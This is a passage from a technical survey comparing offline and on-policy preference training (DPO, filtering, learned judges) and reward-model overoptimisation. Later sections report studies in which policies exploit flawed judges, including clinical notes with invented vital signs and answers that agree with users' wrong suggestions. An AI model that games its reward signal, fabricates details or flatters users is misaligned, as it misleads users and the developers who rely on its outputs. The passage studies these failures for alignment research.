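This effect depends on the loss and the size of the policy. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy only on the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled file closely matched online training. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, lost less performance from shuffling on two of the three datasets tested. The gap between training on ordinary offline pairs and training online shrank more slowly as the policy grew.

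Another possibility is that the offline responses were not good enough. To test this, the researchers had the final online policy write both responses in every pair, and the golden judge labelled them. The same judge had labelled the original pairs, so only the responses had improved. The policy trained on the new pairs barely improved on the starting model and ended up far worse than the policy that wrote them.

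Tang and colleagues then varied the source of each response. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from step 800 of the online run worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000, although both kinds of pair offered a strong contrast. Having at least one response from the starting model seems to have been essential. But these pairs were not clearly better than the original dataset. Its responses were also typical of the starting model, because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on both responses from every pair.

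This seems to conflict with the RSO experiments, in which moving the pairs towards a better policy helped a T5 model of the same size on Reddit summaries. The results probably differ because RSO only selects from responses the starting model has just written. Keeping eight of 64 candidates can make a response at most eight times as common as it was among the candidates, so the KL divergence from the sampling distribution is at most $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Thousands of steps of online training have no such limit, and the final policy may write text that the starting model would almost never produce. This explanation is an inference, since neither study trained on the other's data.

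Tang and colleagues also tested the policies as classifiers. A policy trained on preference pairs can predict which response people prefer by picking the one that has become relatively more likely since training began. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies classified fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy was almost unrelated to response quality.

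The separate judge was a better classifier than any of the policies, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. It received both responses together, which may partly explain its higher accuracy.

All the policies became less likely to write the chosen responses in the dataset, and the drop was steepest in offline training. A contrastive loss allows this as long as the probability of the rejected responses falls further, and the lost probability may go to responses that appear in no pair. In online training, the policy soon samples those responses and the judge scores them, but training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction.

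### Coverage

According to Swamy and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proved that offline methods such as DPO need data that covers every response the trained policy might write, a stronger condition than online methods need. This is because the KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a method that never samples from the policy cannot measure it.

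In the four-response example, suppose the dataset compares only A with B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when B is about twice as likely as A. A policy that meets this condition but writes C 99% of the time has exactly the same loss as one that leaves C at 20%. The first policy has a KL divergence of about 1.5 from the reference policy, but the loss does not reflect this. In online training, a KL penalty would rise as soon as C began to dominate the samples.

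Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt it explains all of it. They point out that adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and that some offline methods work well without any reference policy. In their own experiments, a gap remained between methods with the same form of penalty.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied how coverage changes during training. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and measure coverage by how much the responses vary along each feature or combination of features. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which

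$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(v) \le C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(v)$$

holds in every direction $v$, where $\pi$ is the policy that writes the samples and $\pi^*$ is the target policy. The theorems use the worst value of $C$ for any sampling policy within a given distance $R$ of the target.

A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer cites a source, shows why variation matters. Suppose the target policy cites a source in half of its answers and the starting policy in 1%. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25. Only 2% of random pairs from the starting policy contain one answer with a source and one without, and only those pairs can show whether citing a source is better. If a first round of training raises the rate to 10%, $C$ falls to 2.8 and 18% of pairs become informative. In this way, each round of on-policy training produces better data for the next.

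Kim and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to random pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs, in the worst case, to estimate the target policy's parameters to within an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Both methods need at least $C$ pairs to get started. After that, poor coverage multiplies the whole cost of offline learning, but only a logarithmic part of the cost of on-policy learning.

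With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 100,000 pairs for offline learning and about 3,900 for on-policy learning. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they give 10 million and 250,000. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the advantage of on-policy learning levels off at a factor of $C/R^2$, here 40, because the number of pairs it needs also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The advantage is therefore large only where the starting policy covers the target poorly.

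The theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the log-probability of a response is linear in its features, apart from the starting policy's contribution and a normalising constant. The target policy must belong to this family, and the features of its responses must vary in every direction. The theorems also assume, less obviously, that the true source of preferences labels every new batch. Under this assumption, on-policy training gains new information, so the theorems do not resolve the puzzle about the data processing inequality. If a frozen reward model provides the labels instead, the theorems describe how quickly a policy approaches that model's target, whether or not people would agree with it.

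This makes the theory a good fit for the gap between sampling once and sampling repeatedly with the same judge. It also suggests that a developer can partly make up for old samples by drawing more of them, since the judge's labels require only computing time. That works if $C$ is moderate, but in the worst case $C$ grows exponentially with $R$.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect using the same judge for both kinds of training. On Reddit summaries, they trained Pythia-1.4B, a model from 2023, for five rounds of on-policy DPO, and trained another copy of the same starting model for five passes over the samples from the first round. The model trained on-policy improved steadily, while the one trained on the fixed samples levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

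They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, on general chat, with two samples per prompt and a reward model as judge. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% |
| DPO on samples from the starting model, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

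Training on the fixed samples produced 69% of the improvement from three rounds of new samples. Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger gap on the same benchmark, with offline DPO achieving 46% of the online gain. Their online runs updated the generator far more often and went through a small set of prompts many times.

### Better coverage from fixed data

Fixed data can include responses from sources other than the starting policy. Kim and colleagues used a technique from experimental design to construct a distribution of prompts and responses that makes comparisons informative in every direction. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs per round, where $d$ is the number of features. The number of pairs needed no longer depends on the coverage coefficient $C$.

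A developer could in principle draw the designed half of the data before training. But the method requires a known list of features and a separate optimisation over possible responses for every prompt, which is unrealistic for free-form text. The method does show that old data can be nearly as useful as fresh data if someone chooses it to cover the distinctions the policy will need to make.

How far offline training falls short also depends on the goal. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* considers a developer who wants only the single best response to each prompt, not the target policy's full distribution. It proves that in this case the expected loss of reward falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, so about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$.

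This does not contradict the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, because picking the best response is easier than matching every probability. The proof of the exponential rate requires the best response to beat all others by a fixed margin under every candidate reward function. It also evaluates the top choice among all the responses the reference policy could write, and no developer can search all of those. Coverage still matters, because the rate depends on how often the logged pairs distinguish one candidate reward function from another.

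### When good responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues studied the same problem in experiments on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale preference training. They found that on-policy sampling matters most when the reference policy is unlikely to produce the highest-reward responses. If the reference policy already produces good responses often, offline supervised training can work well.

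Methods that actively lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO does, also outperformed plain imitation, and combining them with on-policy sampling helped further. Tajwar and colleagues attribute both benefits to how quickly these methods concentrate probability on a subset of good responses. Imitation trains the model to cover all the good responses at once, so it moves probability more slowly.

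When good responses are rare, alternating between sampling and training can find them with far fewer samples than a single round. Suppose that the best response has a probability of one in 10,000, so 16 draws include it only 0.16% of the time. If the policy learns to reproduce the best-of-16 distribution perfectly after each round, the probability of the best response rises to 0.16% after the first round, 2.5% after the second and 34% after the third. These three rounds use 48 samples per prompt, whereas a single round would need 4,096 for the same result.

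Real models do not fit the winners perfectly, as RAFT showed, and a search this strong is also more likely to find responses that the judge overrates. But the example shows why renewing the samples even a few times can take much less compute than drawing a very large batch at the start.

The difference disappears with an easier prompt. If the best response has a probability of 20%, sixteen draws contain it 97% of the time, so one round of filtering is enough.

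### Is judging easier than writing?

Coverage explains why repeated sampling helps, but not why a learned judge should help when it adds no information. Swamy and colleagues studied this question with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, again on Reddit summaries. The judge started from the same supervised model as the policy and learned from the same human pairs. The experiments used the DPO loss throughout, with identical settings, and GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries:

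| Training | 1.4B win rate | 2.8B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human pairs, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on judged samples from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on human pairs, then on judged samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper calls the last two methods online DPO, but in each, one fixed policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the judge ranked them, and training used the best and worst. The fourth row is therefore ordinary sampling and filtering. It beat DPO on human pairs by about six points for both models, without new human judgements or fresh samples during training.

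Swamy and colleagues attribute this result to a difference in difficulty between generating and verifying. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and recognising a good summary may likewise take a simpler function than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. A reward model can therefore learn to judge text well from a limited number of comparisons, whereas DPO has to use the same comparisons to learn the harder skill of writing it.

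Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, training the policy on its scores only requires finding the matching policy. RLHF therefore searches only the smaller set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Swamy and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood training restricted to this set would give the same result as RLHF, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction directly on DPO. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the reward model adds no information and only makes better use of the limited dataset.

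Several experiments support this account. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose best-of-N summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model did not help. Judging summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

The researchers also tested two tasks on which the gap should vanish. The first was writing two-word summaries, which requires little planning and should be about as simple as judging them. A round of training on judged samples raised the DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second task scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A model could judge by this metric only if it knew the reference, in which case it could simply write it. Training on judged samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352,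 while a second pass over the original pairs raised it to 0.358.

These results fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. A reward model may be unable to learn ROUGE-L without the reference text, and an inaccurate judge would give no benefit however hard the writing task was. Two-word summaries also leave less room for candidates to differ in quality, so the best and worst of 25 may provide less contrast.

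The responses in the main experiment also came from different sources. The human-labelled pairs contained summaries from many models, while the judge labelled the policy's own summaries. In a further test, the supervised model wrote all the original responses too, and GPT-4o labelled them. Training with DPO on those pairs reached 56.8%, and training with DPO on newly judged samples from the same model reached 58.8%. The lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, which suggests that much of the original benefit came from training on the policy's own text rather than from the judge.

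After DPO on the GPT-4o pairs, a further round with judged samples from the resulting policy raised the win rate to 65.2%. That improvement supports repeated sampling, but the extra round also used the new policy as its reference policy. Kim and colleagues point out that this changes the goal. If each round reached its target exactly, $K$ rounds would produce

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

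which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. Some of the gain from repeated rounds may therefore come from a weaker penalty. The effect can also turn harmful: in the chat experiments by Kim and colleagues, a method that renewed its reference policy every round peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for their judged samples, drawing from the same policy, but win rates rose by only about half a point. The benefit of a judge therefore does not seem to come from a larger training set.

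### A separate judge without new samples

If a separate judge learns more from the comparisons than DPO does, a developer might pass that knowledge to the policy without sampling new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with DP3O, which trains a judge on the human pairs, then uses it to estimate how likely people are to prefer each response in those pairs. The policy trains on a mixture of these probabilities, known as soft labels, and the original labels.

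Soft labels matter because a human label records only one choice. Even if only 60% of people would prefer a response, the label marks it as chosen, and DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses. With a soft label of 0.6, DPO stops widening the gap once the policy predicts a 60% preference. The judge can estimate such probabilities because it was trained on many similar pairs.

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B as both policy and judge, with conversations from Anthropic's public dataset. A reward model built on Mistral-7B stood in for people and supplied both the labels and the final evaluation. The comparison included iterative DPO in three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new samples per prompt. The average win rate combines comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses:

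| Training | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Soft labels closed half of the gap with iterative DPO without any new responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the two results as comparable, but soft labels still fell almost five points short, which is substantial. The gain over DPO was smaller on larger models. With UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

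Zhang and colleagues also tested why a separate reward model learns better. A reward model based on Pythia-1.4B computes its score with a final layer of about 2,000 parameters. A policy's final layer has about 103 million, and its implied reward adds up a separate term for every token in the response. When they trained both on random labels, DPO fitted the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model stayed at chance level.

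DPO is therefore more prone to memorising accidental features of individual pairs, which is consistent with the argument that a judge learns a simpler function. The test used one model and three passes over the data, so it does not rule out that a reward model could memorise the labels under other conditions.

Memorisation should do more damage when the labels contain errors. The researchers retrained every method after flipping a share of the labels at random:

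| Training | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but did worse than training on soft labels. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than the starting model, which won 83% of direct comparisons. Iterative DPO turns even a slight preference from the judge into a hard label, and later rounds build on the mistakes of earlier ones. When the judge's preference is slight, soft labels stay close to 0.5, so they move the policy less.

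### Which explanations fit together

A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate the judge from the samples. They repeated iterative DPO without a separate reward model and let the policy rank its own new responses, through the reward that DPO implies. Together with the earlier results, this gives four combinations:

| Source of the preference signal | Original pairs only | Three rounds of new samples |
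|---|---|---|
| The policy's own implied reward | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| A separate judge | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% |

The judge alone added 4.7 points, new samples alone added 3.5, and the two together added 9.4. The effects are close to additive, so neither explanation makes the other unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because DP3O uses soft labels and iterative DPO uses hard ones. Combining soft labels with new samples raised the win rate to 74.3%.

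Both explanations are consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information about people's preferences the training data can contain, but not how much of that information a network uses. A separate judge extracts more of it from the human comparisons, and fresh samples let the judge evaluate responses that the policy is currently likely to write.

A separate judge is not enough if the responses it labels are unsuitable for training. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a separate judge labelled every pair in the shuffled online data, but those pairs were little better than the original ones on most datasets. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, judged samples from the starting model helped considerably. The results probably differ because the shuffled data contained many responses from later policies, which the starting model would rarely have written.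 This fits the finding that contrastive training needs pairs close to the current policy.

Coverage theory and the findings of Tajwar and colleagues describe the same problem. When good responses are rare under the starting policy, random pairs seldom contain them, but sampling repeatedly as the policy is updated gradually makes them more likely to appear. The result on tripling the number of prompts is consistent with this, since more samples from the same policy do not change what that policy tends to write.

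Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning is fundamentally necessary, but Swamy and colleagues note that a developer with a reward model could in theory calculate the target policy without sampling from the current one. That calculation would have to cover an enormous number of possible responses, so in practice developers still need fresh samples on hard prompts.

Sampling and filtering should keep the full benefit of a separate judge, because it already uses one. But it lacks the chance to find responses that become likely only after some training. It should therefore fall slightly short of online training on prompts that the starting model sometimes answers well, and far short on prompts where a good answer almost never appears among the candidates.

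## What happens when the judge is wrong or out of date?

A filter that keeps the highest-scoring responses also keeps those the judge has overrated. A frozen judge makes more of these errors as the policy's outputs move away from the judge's training data.

### Noise and unfamiliar text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat these as separate problems. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then raises the expected true quality by

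$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the variance of the judge's errors is half the variance of quality, this fraction is two-thirds. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then scores 2.16 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality is only 1.44 above average. With a perfect judge, it would be 1.77 above average.

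In this model, filtering harder wastes some effort but never makes the output worse. Real judges can do more damage because their errors depend on the kind of text they score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge that learns to reward length because longer answers are always better in its training data, and then rewards it even in answers that are far too long. They expect such failures, outside the range of the training data, to cause most of the eventual decline in true quality.

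### How far true reward rises before it falls

To measure that decline, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the small judges and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

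$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

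True reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain disappears at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

In a single round of filtering, true reward approaches its peak slowly as $N$ increases, because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only about as fast as $\log N$. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, true reward peaks at about 150 candidates, but 16 candidates give 90% of the maximum gain and 64 give 99%.

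Repeating the filter with the same judge is riskier. If the policy learned to reproduce the winners exactly after each round, two rounds of best-of-16 would equal one round of best-of-256, and so on:

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single batch | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

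The frozen judge's score would keep rising through all four rounds, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. Real policies imitate the winners less closely than in this example, so they would take longer to reach the peak.

Filtering is not necessarily safer than reinforcement learning for the same increase in the judge's score. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence for a given improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small judge, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in true reward. A single round of filtering does less damage mainly because it stops early.

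In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not help much either. It made training settle sooner but did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training on the filtered responses with DPO can itself cause overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and similar losses, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. The curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Even with a mild filter, therefore, DPO can move the policy well beyond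 the distribution of the filtered responses.

### How many comparisons the judge needs

A judge trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation. In the GPT-3 experiments, judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and more data helped above that number. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

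Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model gives every possible response an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the average reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

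The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ applies to any policy whose divergence from one that ignores the rewards is at most $K$. The other limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and provide no information about responses outside the comparisons. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, whose average value grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

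Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors. For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$, so the useful batch size grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as judges. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results for both best-of-N and direct reweighting of the policy. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

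All of those comparisons were between responses from one fixed policy. The theorem also assumes that the developer picks the pairs without any information about their rewards, so it does not cover a developer who uses earlier labels to decide what people compare next.

### Retraining the judge between rounds

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining should achieve in theory. Suppose that a developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new judge before each one. If every new judge is as accurate near its own starting point as the first judge was, each round gains $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$. The total is

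$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Retraining thus adds $b\,d\log k$. The returns diminish, since going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. Retraining leaves $a$ unchanged, so the loss from random noise in the scores stays the same.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, again standing in for people, labelled the pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter judge and optimised the policy against it with PPO.

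The best method was to train each judge on the pooled comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the supervised model every time. The gap between the judge's scores and the true reward narrowed with each round. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Because this recipe restarts the policy each round, a run that kept the first judge would repeat the first round. The first round therefore reasonably shows what happens with a frozen judge. In that round, true reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retrained judges and the same restarts, true reward stayed positive.

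New labels helped even when the number of labels stayed the same. One version trained each judge on only the latest 1,000 instructions, so the fourth judge had no more data than the first, yet it avoided the collapse. The improvement must have come from which responses the labels covered. Training on all four sets together worked even better at divergences between 50 and 200, so the number of labels also mattered.

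Wolf and colleagues also tried combining old and new judges. Averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the newest judge alone. With larger judges (160 million parameters), averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the pooled recipe by the fourth round, but both methods require running every judge on every response.

Continuing from the previous policy instead of restarting was the least reliable choice. The policy overoptimised in the early rounds and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Iterative DPO may have the same problem, because each round usually continues from the last policy.

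The divergences in this study are much larger than filtering alone can produce. Best-of-64, for example, has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, so the collapse at 200 is more relevant to long reinforcement learning runs than to one round of filtering. The models were also tiny, even by 2025 standards.

### A weak judge on unfamiliar samples

Fresh samples can even be harmful if the judge has never learned to assess that kind of text. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small judges on 30% of a set of human comparisons and had them label the remaining pairs. Their method, confidence-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), multiplies the loss on each pair by

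$$2\,\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 1,$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A tie gets no weight, a one-point lead gets a weight of 0.46 and a three-point lead 0.91.

On fixed pairs, CW-DPO did better than DPO trained on all the human labels, even though its 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge agreed with people only 61% to 65% of the time. Across four datasets, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with CW-DPO had an average success rate of 70.6%, compared with 65.1% for DPO. The success rate is how often an independent reward model scored the trained policy's response above the supervised starting model's.

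Afzali and colleagues then had the weak judge label fresh responses from a Qwen2.5-3B policy during training:

| Judge and responses | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, fixed pairs | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Weak judge, fresh samples | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Ready-made reward model, fresh samples | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On summaries, the policy trained with the weak judge on fresh samples scored below its starting model more often than above it. The paper gives the same fixed-pair figures elsewhere for another policy, OPT-13B. Its other results for Qwen2.5-3B, 73.3% and 62.7%, would put fresh samples at a larger disadvantage.

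The weak judge and the ready-made reward model both had about 0.5 billion parameters, so size does not explain the weak judge's failure. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the weak judge's training data, which included only responses from the human dataset. The policy's new responses looked quite different. This explanation is plausible, but the two judges had different training histories, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Confidence weighting offers little protection here. Like DP3O's soft labels, it reduces the harm from slight preferences, but a judge can also assign high confidence to a wrong preference when the text is unlike its training data.

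The result does not show that sampling and filtering is safer than online training. The fixed pairs came from an existing dataset. When filtering, the judge scores the policy's own samples, so the same mismatch can occur before training starts. Swamy and colleagues got good results with a judge that had learned from other models' summaries, but that judge and the policy started from the same model. A developer can check for the problem by asking people to label a few of the policy's samples and measuring how often the judge agrees with them.

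### Which outputs should experts check?

Checking the judge on random samples from the starting policy may miss the errors that matter most. A judge can be accurate on almost everything the starting policy writes and still overrate a rare kind of response, which training then makes common. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs experts should label so that a developer can correct the judge before training begins.

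Let $h$ be the experts' score, $r$ the corrected judge's score and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. Compared with the target policy for $h$, the target policy for $r$ loses at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

in true reward minus the KL penalty. The variance measures the errors that remain on the kind of outputs that the experts saw. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a policy that training might produce and its probability under $\rho$. If training could make a response a thousand times as common as it was in the experts' sample, $C(\rho)$ is at least a thousand.

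The envelope is the distribution that minimises the worst-case coverage factor. Each response's probability under the envelope is proportional to the highest probability it has under the target policy of any reward function within a chosen distance of the judge's. In practice, a developer optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge and samples from it. Rejection sampling then accepts outputs with a higher probability if the policy rarely writes them. The guarantee assumes that the experts' scores lie within the chosen distance of the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say is usually impossible to verify.

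They tested the method on clinical notes written by Qwen3-4B from transcripts of medical visits. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rewarded complete documentation and therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a pulse or blood pressure that nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the policy then trained with DPO against the revised judge:

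| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The starting policy so rarely invented several vital signs that eight of its notes were unlikely to reveal the problem.

A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. The starting policy gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. With only two possible answers to each question, the researchers could calculate the optimised policy exactly:

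| Source of labelled answers | Wrong answers after 256 labels | Samples needed to label every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Policy optimised against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Most of the benefit came from labelling outputs of the policy that the judge's errors had already influenced. On the clinical notes, skipping the envelope's reweighting did no harm. After 64 training updates, 29 of 192 notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the labelled outputs came from the starting policy, compared with four with the envelope and one with plain samples from the judge-optimised policy. The reweighting did matter in a simulation where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The optimised policy mostly produced the kind the judge overrated most, so labels on its outputs left the other three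 uncorrected.

Sampling and filtering already produces outputs of roughly this type, since the filter keeps the responses the judge rates most highly. Having people label some of these responses before training would be a cheap way to find the judge's worst errors, though only those that appear among the candidates. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not test this.

### What new human labels add

A learned judge can score any new response immediately, but its scores add no new evidence about what people prefer. If it misjudges a kind of response that nobody has compared, scoring more responses will not correct the mistake. People have to review the new responses themselves and give preferences that contradict the judge's scores.

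Wolf and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) with the first use of repeated rounds of human labelling. Anthropic's reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses because the original data contained too few of them, so the company collected new comparisons of outputs from improved policies. It restarted the policy from the same model in each round, the approach that later did best in the Pythia experiments. Meta similarly collected successive batches of human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

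Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) say in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* that developers replace raters with reward models trained on old comparisons because collecting labels during a run is expensive. Their algorithm first estimates from the old comparisons which outputs are good, then revises that estimate using numerical scores on new outputs. It relies more on the old comparisons if the original raters were knowledgeable and consistent.

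A developer can also get more from each label by choosing which responses people compare. PILAF cut costs by over 40% through its choice of pairs, and the full online method of Asghari and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline RLHF. That method also updated the reward model continually, so its saving does not come only from the choice of pairs.

Both savings come from experiments with simulated raters. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, because the policy's judge has not yet learned the simulated raters' preferences. But real people are less consistent and have to be available while training runs, so the savings could be smaller in practice.

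Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse arrangement, in which a model simulates the behaviour and people supply the preferences. One of their motivating cases is intensive care, where trying out treatments on patients could kill them but clinicians can still say which of two courses of treatment they prefer. The method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

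1. Learn from past records how the environment responds to each action.
2. Find the policies that would be best under some reward function consistent with the labels so far.
3. Choose two of these policies whose outcomes are the hardest to rank, and simulate a course of events under each.
4. Ask an expert which one is better, update the reward estimates and repeat.

The simulations avoid situations that the records cover poorly, because the learned model of the environment may be wrong there. The table gives the number of preference labels needed to come within 20 points of the best possible result, on a scale from 0 to 100:

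| Task | Pairs from past records | Simulated pairs | Pairs from the actual environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

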